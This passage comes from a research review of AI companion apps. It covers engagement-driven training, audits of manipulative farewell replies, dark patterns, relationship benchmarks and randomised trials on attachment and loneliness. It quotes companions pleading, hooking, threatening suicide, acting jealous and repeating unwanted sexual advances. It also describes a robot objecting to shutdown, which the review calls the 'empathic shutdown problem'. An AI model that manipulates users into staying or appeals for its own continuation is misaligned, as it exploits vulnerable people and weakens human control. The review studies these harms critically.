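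At one stage, Nie and colleagues chose training conversations with low scores from the reward model. The model scored long conversations lower, so this method picked role-play and romantic chats four times too often. They noticed and changed the method, but a company that hadn't noticed would have concentrated its training on romance without intending to. Meta also let the model send pictures without being asked, which resembles the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine. Breadth rose by 2.1 percent in that version, but this is weak evidence that unpredictability played a part, because the version contained other improvements and people may simply like pictures.

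Nie and colleagues say that the characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being. They tracked engagement, safety, adherence to a character's description and a dozen features of style, but reported no measure of well-being.

### Jealousy by instruction, and companies that publish less

The main evidence about xAI comes from former employees and leaked text rather than a company paper. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that Musk repeatedly championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings during 2025. The metric measures how long people spend talking to Grok, the company's chatbot. In the same period, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious companion with an animated, anime-style body.

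The Post obtained Ani's hidden instructions from the Grok website's code. They told the model to be extremely jealous and possessive, to shout expletives when jealous, and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for xAI's other companions told them to build a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now", and to ask a fun question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Musk has predicted that AI companions will raise the birth rate, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*.

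Some researchers expect engagement optimisation to produce jealousy. But someone wrote jealousy into the prompt for xAI's companion Ani, so a companion's jealousy doesn't by itself show that training produced it. xAI has published no test of whether the jealousy kept users active for longer. The company may have guessed that customers would enjoy it.

Much less is public about the best-known companion companies. Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika opaque, and no engagement target comparable to Meta's is publicly known at either company. Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. In 2020 these attachments led to an argument inside OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, thought it risky to let Replika use the technology,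 while others held that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI repeatedly revises the hidden instructions of Ash, its chatbot for mental-health support. The company tries up to three alternatives at a time, all reviewed by clinicians, and drops any that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. It chooses among the rest mainly by the share of users who return the next day. Slingshot says it chose this over a direct measure of welfare, such as the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, because software automatically logs who returns, whereas people tire of questionnaires and stop answering. The paper also reports that Ash's users improve more on the PHQ-9 the more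 they engage.

That last argument has two weaknesses. People who are recovering may find it easier to keep using an app, so improvement may be causing engagement. And even if talking to Ash does help, an extra visit prompted by a change of wording may help less than one the user wanted to make. Slingshot's screening is better than anything in Chai's paper, but it tests how the chatbot talks, so it can't detect a user who returns daily and gets worse.

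### Why the users came back

The central finding is solid because Chai and Meta assigned users to chatbots at random, so the chatbots must have caused the differences in how those users behaved. Producing the effect also took few resources. Chai got its labels from logs it already had, and each reward model in the thirty-day test was about a fiftieth of the size of the chatbot it steered.

The experiments provide much less evidence about why people stayed. A reward model could produce the same retention figure by removing nonsense, flattering users or making them feel needed. Chai's results lean towards the first explanation, since avoiding rejected replies increased retention the most. The effect of a one-second delay also suggests a cause other than attachment, since faster replies are unlikely to make people fall in love. But the staff who tried HH noticed that it flattered them and tended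 to prolong conversations. Modern models seldom produce nonsense, so further gains in engagement may have to come from something else.

The tests also didn't measure whether people were glad to have stayed. HH won its trial with users, then drew loud complaints within two days of its full release. The people who complained in public may not resemble those in the trial, so the complaints don't prove that the trial users were unhappy, but OpenAI had no figures that could settle the question. Chai and Meta also report nothing about what users wanted from the rest of their lives before and after. A company could find out by asking a random sample from each group at the start and again after a month, much as Chai already interrupted people to ask for star ratings. The company would also have to reach people who had left, since those still on the app after a month are the most likely to speak well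 of it.

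## What companion apps do to keep users from leaving

The companies that tested engagement on live users reported how long people stayed, but very little about what the chatbots said to keep them. Outside researchers can find out by using the apps. The goodbye is a good moment to study because the user has just made clear that he wants to leave, and the app can either accept that or try to keep him.

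### Two hundred goodbyes to each app

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app, each time in a new chat or with a new account, and two of them checked every reply for emotional manipulation.

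Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 (37.4 percent) were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

Only the companions' side of these conversations was real, though the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The companions had also chatted with their users for only a few minutes, and casually. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. The audit shows what the apps do by default, but not how they treat someone who has been in love with a companion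 for a year.

The researchers found that users said goodbye in only 12 percent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish and 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. A manipulative reply to a goodbye would therefore mostly reach the more engaged users.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. The table gives an example of each and its share of those replies. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. The last two columns come from separate experiments on people.

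| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleading | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hook | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
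| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |

### Why people stayed

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one that used one of five tactics. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

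Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The hook worked best, drawing an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of up to 14 times more engagement. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye. The hook kept people in the app about 80 seconds longer. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

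Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In the second experiment, the hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57.

This looks like a small case of wanting without liking, since people wanted to hear more without expecting more pleasure from it. But the enjoyment questions measured whether people had expected continuing to be fun, not whether the extra minute was fun. Curiosity about an unfinished remark is also much milder than the craving that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, and it usually ends once the person gets the answer.

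Anger is even less consistent with the idea. It led people to write more but not to stay longer, and some wrote mainly to scold Jessie. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in 75 percent the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one told the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Chai's reward model would have counted both the complaints and the polite replies as signs of success.

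Nobody followed these participants to see whether they would come back another day. A separate group of 1,137 people read a single exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Pleading and restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop. The hook, which had kept people longest, put them off least, and they were no more likely to say they would stop than after a neutral reply. If real users react in the same way, a company that selected tactics for retention would drop the threats and the pleading but keep the hook.

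### Four traits, and the behaviour that goes with them

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the companion apps Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu in November 2025. They followed a script from sign-up to cancelling a subscription and noted every "dark pattern", a design that benefits the company at the user's expense. They counted 276, although some were ordinary sales tricks, such as a large subscribe button beside a tiny one to decline.

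For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared extracts from their chats. About a third had fallen for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and the participants chose which extracts to share, so the study can show that something happens but not how often.

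*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by the computer scientist Bradley Knox and colleagues, offers a way to organise these studies' findings. It traces possible paths from causes, such as training for engagement, to traits of the companion, and from those traits to harms, such as isolation. All of these paths are hypotheses that Knox and colleagues did not test. They analyse four traits in detail and another fourteen briefly. They count users as harmed if they are worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion can harm someone even if it leaves them better off than they would be with no companion.

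**The absence of a natural endpoint** means that the relationship can go on indefinitely unless the user ends it, whereas human relationships end when people die, move away or fall out. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who stopped talking to the companion for a day out of worry about what would become of her if they could never talk again.

Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. All three also track the "relationship" in levels, and reaching a new level can unlock more intimacy. Chen and Hiniker's participants described endless coaxing, in which the companion ended each message with another question. One young man told his companion that talking had made him feel better, which might have ended the conversation. The companion asked him to describe the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him if he preferred to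 stay quiet.

A companion could be designed to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues point out that some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home. Children were upset when a neglected one died, so how a companion leaves probably matters a good deal.

**Vulnerability to shutdown** means a companion that never ends the relationship can still disappear overnight if its maker closes the service or changes the model. In Japan, owners of Sony's robot dogs held mourning ceremonies for them after repairs were no longer available. This trait doesn't keep anyone on an app, but it adds risk to the attachment that the other three traits tend to deepen.

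**High attachment anxiety** means that the companion behaves like an insecure partner who is jealous, needs constant reassurance and reacts badly to absence. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, it would ask again and again whether she really did. Another began calling her human boyfriend "my boy best friend" because her companion reacted a little better to that. When she visited her boyfriend's city, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with him.

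In the worst case, a 21-year-old woman's Character.AI companion called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the companion wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

**Arousing protectiveness** works through the user's concern for the companion. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small robot objected fearfully to being switched off. People left it on more often than when it didn't object, and many gave compassion as their reason. Knox and colleagues worry that people might one day refuse to switch off an AI even if they believe it is dangerous, and call this the "empathic shutdown problem".

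In everyday use the effect is smaller but easy to see. When a student told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. When Rauh and colleagues told the apps they were going to unsubscribe, Nomi's companion sent a message begging them not to go and saying it would miss them deeply. They acknowledge that this was one message to one tester, but it resembles the pleading in the farewell study.

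Chen and Hiniker also found behaviour that fits none of the four traits. Companions escalated the relationship unprompted. One ended an essay it had written for a user by thanking "my human partner", and another more or less proposed marriage at a playground. Two women described unwanted sexual advances. One told her companion to stop, and it apologised but then began again. When the other argued with her companion about it, it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Other users welcomed sexual content and had chosen their app for it, so the complaint here is about consent.

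Companions also started arguments. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and she then had to win him back. Doing so used up her free messages for the day, and she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The quarrel that ends at a paywall fits this definition almost perfectly. The suicide threat was certainly harmful, but it is a poor fit because it drove away a customer, possibly for good, and it is hard to see how that served the product.

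Not every companion tried to keep its user from other people. When one woman told her Replika that she would rather go out and meet people, it encouraged her to go, but added that she would always have it to come back to. A good friend might say the same, and whether this is kind or clingy probably depends on how often she hears it.

### Tests of whether models keep their distance

Benchmarks make models easier to compare by sending them all the same messages. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) listed behaviours found in Reddit posts by people who had grown close to a chatbot, then used three language models to write 368 user messages illustrating them. In one message, the user says that only the chatbot truly understands them. Another model judged whether each reply to these messages encouraged the bond, for instance by flattering the user or claiming feelings, or kept a boundary,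 such as by mentioning that the chatbot was a program or suggesting human company.

All four models in the test encouraged the bond more than they kept boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. The standard was strict, since even a friendly follow-up question could count as an attempt to keep the user talking. The models seldom made the most worrying suggestion, that AI was better than human company. These models are now more than a year old, and the test looked at only one reply at a time.

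*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. Ten models played companions in 1,300 invented situations, while a simulated user tried to provoke a particular kind of harmful behaviour, such as controlling the user. On average, the companion behaved harmfully in 9.8 percent of conversations when it replied once and in 28.1 percent when it replied seven times. In most of the seven-reply conversations where it did so, its first reply was harmless, so tests like *INTIMA* are likely to miss much of this behaviour.

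Failure rates varied widely between models. After seven replies, the rate was 5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 58 percent for Qwen3-32B, an older open model from China. A company's choice of model may matter as much as anything it writes into the persona. But the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter them.

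Liao and colleagues also conclude that even the safest models fail more often on harms specific to relationships than on general ones such as hate speech. In the five safest models, the failure rate was 9.5 percent for the four relationship categories and 6.4 percent for the rest. Nearly all of this difference comes from infidelity, since the other three relationship categories (disregard, control and manipulation) average about 6.5 percent.

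*CompanionBench* (2026) compared 28 models as emotional companions and found that they mostly failed by offering warmth in place of substance, so clinging may not be the most common fault. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the live Replika app with simulated users in 25 high-risk situations, over 1,674 pairs of messages. Replika's supportive replies and its mirroring of the user could reinforce harmful behaviour. A companion like this might keep someone for years without ever begging them to stay. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks replies for flattery as well as for hooks that prolong the conversation.

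### Where the behaviour comes from

A companion may beg its user not to leave because training for engagement rewarded such replies, because someone wrote it as a clingy character, as xAI did with Ani, or because the model is continuing the scene as a romance novel would. The user sees the same sentence in each case, so an outside audit can't tell these causes apart. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

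The results suggest, though only weakly, that the companies did not carefully optimise their goodbyes to prolong conversations. Chai has published more than any of the other five about training its chatbots for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation apart from Flourish. The apps' two most common tactics, complaining that the user was leaving too soon and pleading, were also the least effective at keeping people talking in the experiment. Hooks were far more effective but made up only 16 percent of the manipulative replies, when careful optimisation should have made them much more common. The evidence is weak because pleading may work better on people who are already attached than on strangers who have talked to Jessie for 15 minutes.

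How the characters were written clearly explains some cases. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had made, based on a mentally ill man in a book. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", and Linky has a category for obsessive and violent lovers. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the farewell study sampled at random from the popular characters each app displayed. If many people are drawn to jealous characters, an app that promotes whatever is popular will spread them without training any model to be jealous. This would still be selection for engagement, but through the customers' own choices.

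It is also plausible that companions are imitating their training text. Knox and colleagues point out that this text presumably contains plenty of jealousy, from online forums as well as fiction. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a reporter, that he wasn't happily married and that he was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft probably didn't design a search engine's chatbot to say such things. The companion that grabbed its user's arm put the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play, which suggests that the model learned this from such text.

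Kaffee and colleagues argue that bonding behaviour emerges naturally when developers train a model to follow instructions. They tested only finished models, though, so they can't separate the effects of that training from what the models had already learned from novels and forums.

The reason a companion begs a user to stay makes little difference to that user, and Rauh and colleagues' definition of a dark pattern doesn't depend on the designer's intention. But the cause matters to anyone trying to stop the behavior. If training keeps making companions clingy, rewriting a persona won't help for long. Changing the training won't help much either if users keep choosing possessive characters.

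Outside researchers could narrow the question by creating the same plain, even-tempered character on every app that allows it and repeating the 200 goodbyes. Any remaining differences between apps would have to come from the model or the company's hidden instructions. To isolate the effect of engagement training, they would need to compare the same model, with the same instructions, before and after that training, but only the companies have both versions.

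## Randomised trials of companionship with AI

Only a company can compare its chatbot before and after engagement training. Outside researchers can instead make several versions of an open model that differ mainly in how strongly they encourage users to form a relationship with them, and randomly assign people to each version. Kirk and colleagues did this in Britain in the spring of 2025. Their trial is probably the closest test so far of the worry about AI partners. Other researchers have assigned people to use ChatGPT or Replika, or to go without AI for a fortnight.

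### One model at five levels of warmth

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to these while the model is writing. It pushes the replies in a chosen direction without retraining the model. If *h* is the model's own list at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the next layer receives

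*h* + λ*v*,

where λ is the dose.

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They adjusted *v* so that adding it made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, more likely to write the first kind of reply, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The model was warmest at a dose of +1, where it joked, professed feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 its behaviour was unchanged. The trial also used doses of −0.5 and +0.5.

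Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate test with 297 people, each increase in steering dose made the model seem more relationship-seeking, and its replies stayed coherent.

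The vector also made the model more sycophantic. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 percent between doses of −1.5 and +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who got the warmer models therefore probably got more flattery too, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. A company tuning for engagement might well produce both.

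The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked with their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. 1,820 of them finished. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person's dose, whether they discussed their own emotional lives or debated government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between one conversation and twenty are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

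### What a month did to liking and attachment

After every conversation, participants rated the model on a scale from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging). In the first session the relationship-seeking models, those with a positive dose, scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this narrowing came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding models, which gained 0.19 points a session. The relationship-seeking models lost 0.17 points a session, or only about 3 points over the month. Participants found the two kinds of model about equally helpful.

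This matters for the selection claim because a company that compared versions by first-session ratings would choose a warm one, although most of its advantage would disappear within a month.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues used this rating to measure separation distress, which was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. It also rose in every group by about 2 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. Sadness about losing the pay may explain part of this rise, but not the gap between warm and cold models, because the pay was the same for both. The warm models also made people feel better understood, by 10 points, though this feeling faded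 over the month, and faster with the warmer models.

At the end, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Those who had talked with relationship-seeking models scored 5.8 points higher, after adjusting for their initial answers. Talking about emotions instead of policy raised the score by 7.5 points. Neither effect was detectable in people who had talked to a model only once. This is good evidence that repeated contact with a relationship-seeking model makes people want more of it. It does not show whether they wanted less of anything else, which is the more worrying part of the preference claim.

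The trial's one behavioural test gave a less clear result. The researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and that they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Even so, 44 percent said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to a model only once. But on average people were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking model than to a relationship-avoiding one, partly because surprisingly many said goodbye to the coldest model. About 16 percent of those who did felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other doses, perhaps because it had answered their goodbyes as coldly as their other messages.

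Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social ties). The margin of error for emotional health was ±0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed only a very small effect.

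People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who talked once, the policy debaters had improved, while those who talked about their feelings had not got worse. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who talked about their feelings could have spent the time on something better for them. This is plausible, but it relies on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies.

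Participants clearly noticed when their model remembered earlier conversations, but this hardly changed how much they liked it or how attached they became. Relationship-seeking models without memory even seemed more personalised than they were. Over a month of short talks, a warm manner may therefore matter more than an accurate memory. This may not hold for a partner someone has talked to about their family for two years.

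Participants also placed the warm models 14 points further towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in the trial. They came to believe slightly more strongly (by about 5 points) that AI systems in general are really conscious and have feelings, though most still doubted it. De Freitas proposes that companions trigger an urge to give care, which would require users to sense someone who needs it. The trial suggests that a month of warm conversation can strengthen that impression.

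### The most effective dose was a moderate one

At a dose of about +0.5, people found the model most engaging, became most attached to it and had the strongest desire for AI companionship in future. At +1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A program that claims to have had a childhood may cause similar discomfort.

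On the same scale, the median model released in 2025 had a dose of 0.28, more than halfway to the peak. Kirk and colleagues found an upward trend across 100 models, equivalent very roughly to another 0.4 a year. If that trend has continued, a typical 2026 model would be at the peak or a little beyond it.

A company that tuned a companion for engagement would therefore stop at the point where it seemed friendly and interested, rather than make it as clingy as possible, and an outside auditor might find nothing wrong with it. The peak is also an average over people with different tastes. Some participants probably preferred the coldest model, and someone looking for a romantic partner might respond best to the warmest. A companion that adjusted itself every night could find each user's peak, and could then have larger effects than any single dose had in this trial.

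### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages could hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. For each participant, they fitted one line to the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, which they treated as liking, and another to the weekly ratings of sadness, which they treated as wanting. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

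| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The 23 percent who liked the AI less and wanted it more fit what Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile. This pattern resembles the wanting without liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction.

Kirk and colleagues measured how much relationship-seeking contributed by calculating a "number needed to harm", a figure from epidemiology. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between people with and without the exposure. For every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more fitted the profile. The figure was also 23 for discussing emotions instead of policy. Among people with both exposures, as companion users would normally have, there was one extra case for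 every 11 people, compared with those who had neither.

One in 23 is about 4 extra cases per 100 people, and one in 11 is about 9. Both are much smaller than 23 per 100 because the profile was also common among people with cold models. The paper's odds ratio implies that about 21 percent of people with cold models had it, against about 25 percent of people with warm models. Most cases must therefore have a cause other than relationship-seeking. A likely cause is that sadness rose in most people as the study ended, so anyone who had also grown a little bored fell into this group.

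The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for an increase in risk. For relationship-seeking alone, the result was *p* = 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. The result for warm models and emotional talk combined was much stronger, at *p* = 0.002, and would still be significant in a two-sided test.

A more serious doubt is whether sadness measures wanting. People can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another, and a patient with a strong urge to gamble may not feel sad at all. The participants could not show a craving for the AI, because they were paid to talk to it at set times and could not open the app whenever they wanted. The intention to seek AI companionship is a better measure of wanting, but Kirk and colleagues did not use it to sort people into profiles.

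"Harm" is also too strong a word for what the study measured. The profile depends only on whether two lines slope up or down, so a person whose ratings barely changed counts as much as one whose ratings changed a lot. The profile is not a clinical diagnosis, and the relationship-seeking models did not worsen people's health on average. At the end, 93 percent of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

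Other features of the trial suggest that it understates what a real companion can do. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, the conversations lasted minutes, and the design included no romance. Most participants had also not sought out an AI companion, which could bias the results in either direction. A lonely person who chooses a companion might become much more attached than these participants did, and might also benefit more.

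### Whom people would rather confide in

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question the British trial left open, whether people who want more contact with an AI want less contact with other people. In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. One group received daily prompts on personal topics, another received prompts on impersonal topics, and a third could talk about anything. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to a human about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose an AI.

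In the group with personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among people who could talk about anything, preference for a human fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. The group with impersonal topics hardly changed. All three groups used ChatGPT for a month, so familiarity with it can't explain the difference between them.

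Preference for humans fell as preference for AI rose, even though participants answered the two questions separately and could have said yes to both. This makes the study better evidence for the preference claim than anything in the British trial. The shift occurred without anyone telling ChatGPT to be supportive, though GPT-4o was hardly a neutral model, since OpenAI had trained it partly on users' choices between answers.

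Shi and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they would choose may not match what they do. For example, a participant who has learned that ChatGPT is a decent listener may say so on a form but keep ringing her sister.

They also ran shorter experiments in which some people talked to another person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger from the study. They then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other for five minutes. The final analysis covered 944 people. The AI scored higher than the human listeners on empathy and enjoyment only among people who had asked for an AI. An analysis of the conversations found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference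 seems to have come from the participants' attitudes.

Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that experiencing one kind of support leads people to choose it again. They emphasise the attraction of AI, but most of the gap came from people who had expected to prefer an AI and changed their minds after five minutes with a stranger. The group sizes show that about 68 percent of the people given an AI had wanted one from the start, so that share barely changed. Among the people given a human, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62 to 45.5 percent. People who talked with a stranger also found them less judgemental than they had feared.

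Path dependence seems to favour people at least as strongly as it favours AI when people are available to talk to, but at two in the morning the app is often the only option.

### The rest of the OpenAI and MIT trial

The 28-day preference results come from a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report its main findings separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The trial randomly assigned participants a conversation topic and a way of using ChatGPT, either by text, by speech with a neutral voice or by speech with a more expressive one. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four main outcomes as loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

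The first version of the MIT paper, in March 2025, reported that voice and topic affected some of these outcomes. The revised version found no significant effects of either. It still found a correlation between choosing to use the chatbot more and having worse outcomes.

That correlation is easy to misread as causal because it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised the topic and the voice, but each participant decided how long to keep talking after the required five minutes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked for longer, and on this point the trial is no more conclusive than a survey. The effect of heavier use matters because engagement optimisation increases use. A trial could easily randomise the amount of use, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

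Across the papers, participants became more willing to confide in an AI but were not detectably lonelier than people who had spent the month on impersonal topics. In the British trial, too, participants' wishes changed while their wellbeing largely did not. Preferences may change first and social lives later, or these changes in preference may do little harm, but a month is too short to tell.

### Short relief and lasting loneliness

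The evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes largely from experiments that measured loneliness soon after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. They also tested different versions of the chatbot to see why. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine, a chatbot told to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful without empathy reduced it slightly. A friendly, empathetic one reduced it most, after a single 15-minute conversation.

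So a warm manner seems to be a large part of the relief, which doesn't come just from having something to do. One participant in a week-long version said "it feels really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen". This benefit is real, but warmth also made people more attached in the British trial, so a company could not easily remove the attachment and keep the comfort.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested for a lasting effect on loneliness among 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, the students texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with another first-year student, or wrote a brief journal entry. The team based Sam's design on research on relationships (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only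 the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that Sam did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

These findings are compatible, because someone can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of a fortnight. It also matters that the stranger was a classmate. A classmate could become a friend, which many students hope for in their first weeks at university. A stranger on the other side of the country might have helped no more than Sam did.

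### A trial with a real companion app

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants either to chat with Replika, a companion app, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days or to play word games such as Wordle. Sam and the steered models, by contrast, were built by researchers for their own studies, and ChatGPT is a general assistant.

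Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought their relationships were going. On days 7 and 14, its users agreed more than the players did with statements such as "I want or need company right now", scoring about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference had gone. If Replika satisfied the need for company, one would expect its users to agree less than the players. The daily chats may have reminded people of what they lacked, but a temporary difference on one of several measures could also be due to chance.

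People who wanted company at the start of the study tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it affected their interactions with family and friends more, mostly for the better. Their scores on a standard scale of social health showed no such change, so they may have been mistaken about the benefit, or the scale may have been too crude to detect it.

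When Guingrich and Graziano followed up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, as De Freitas points out. This is evidence against the view that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But the researchers had asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive, and non-paying users presumably had no access to its romantic mode. The trial was also small. If one person in 50 is prone to fall in love with such an app, the 78 Replika users who finished would have included only one or two such people.

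### Adding AI to people's lives and taking it away

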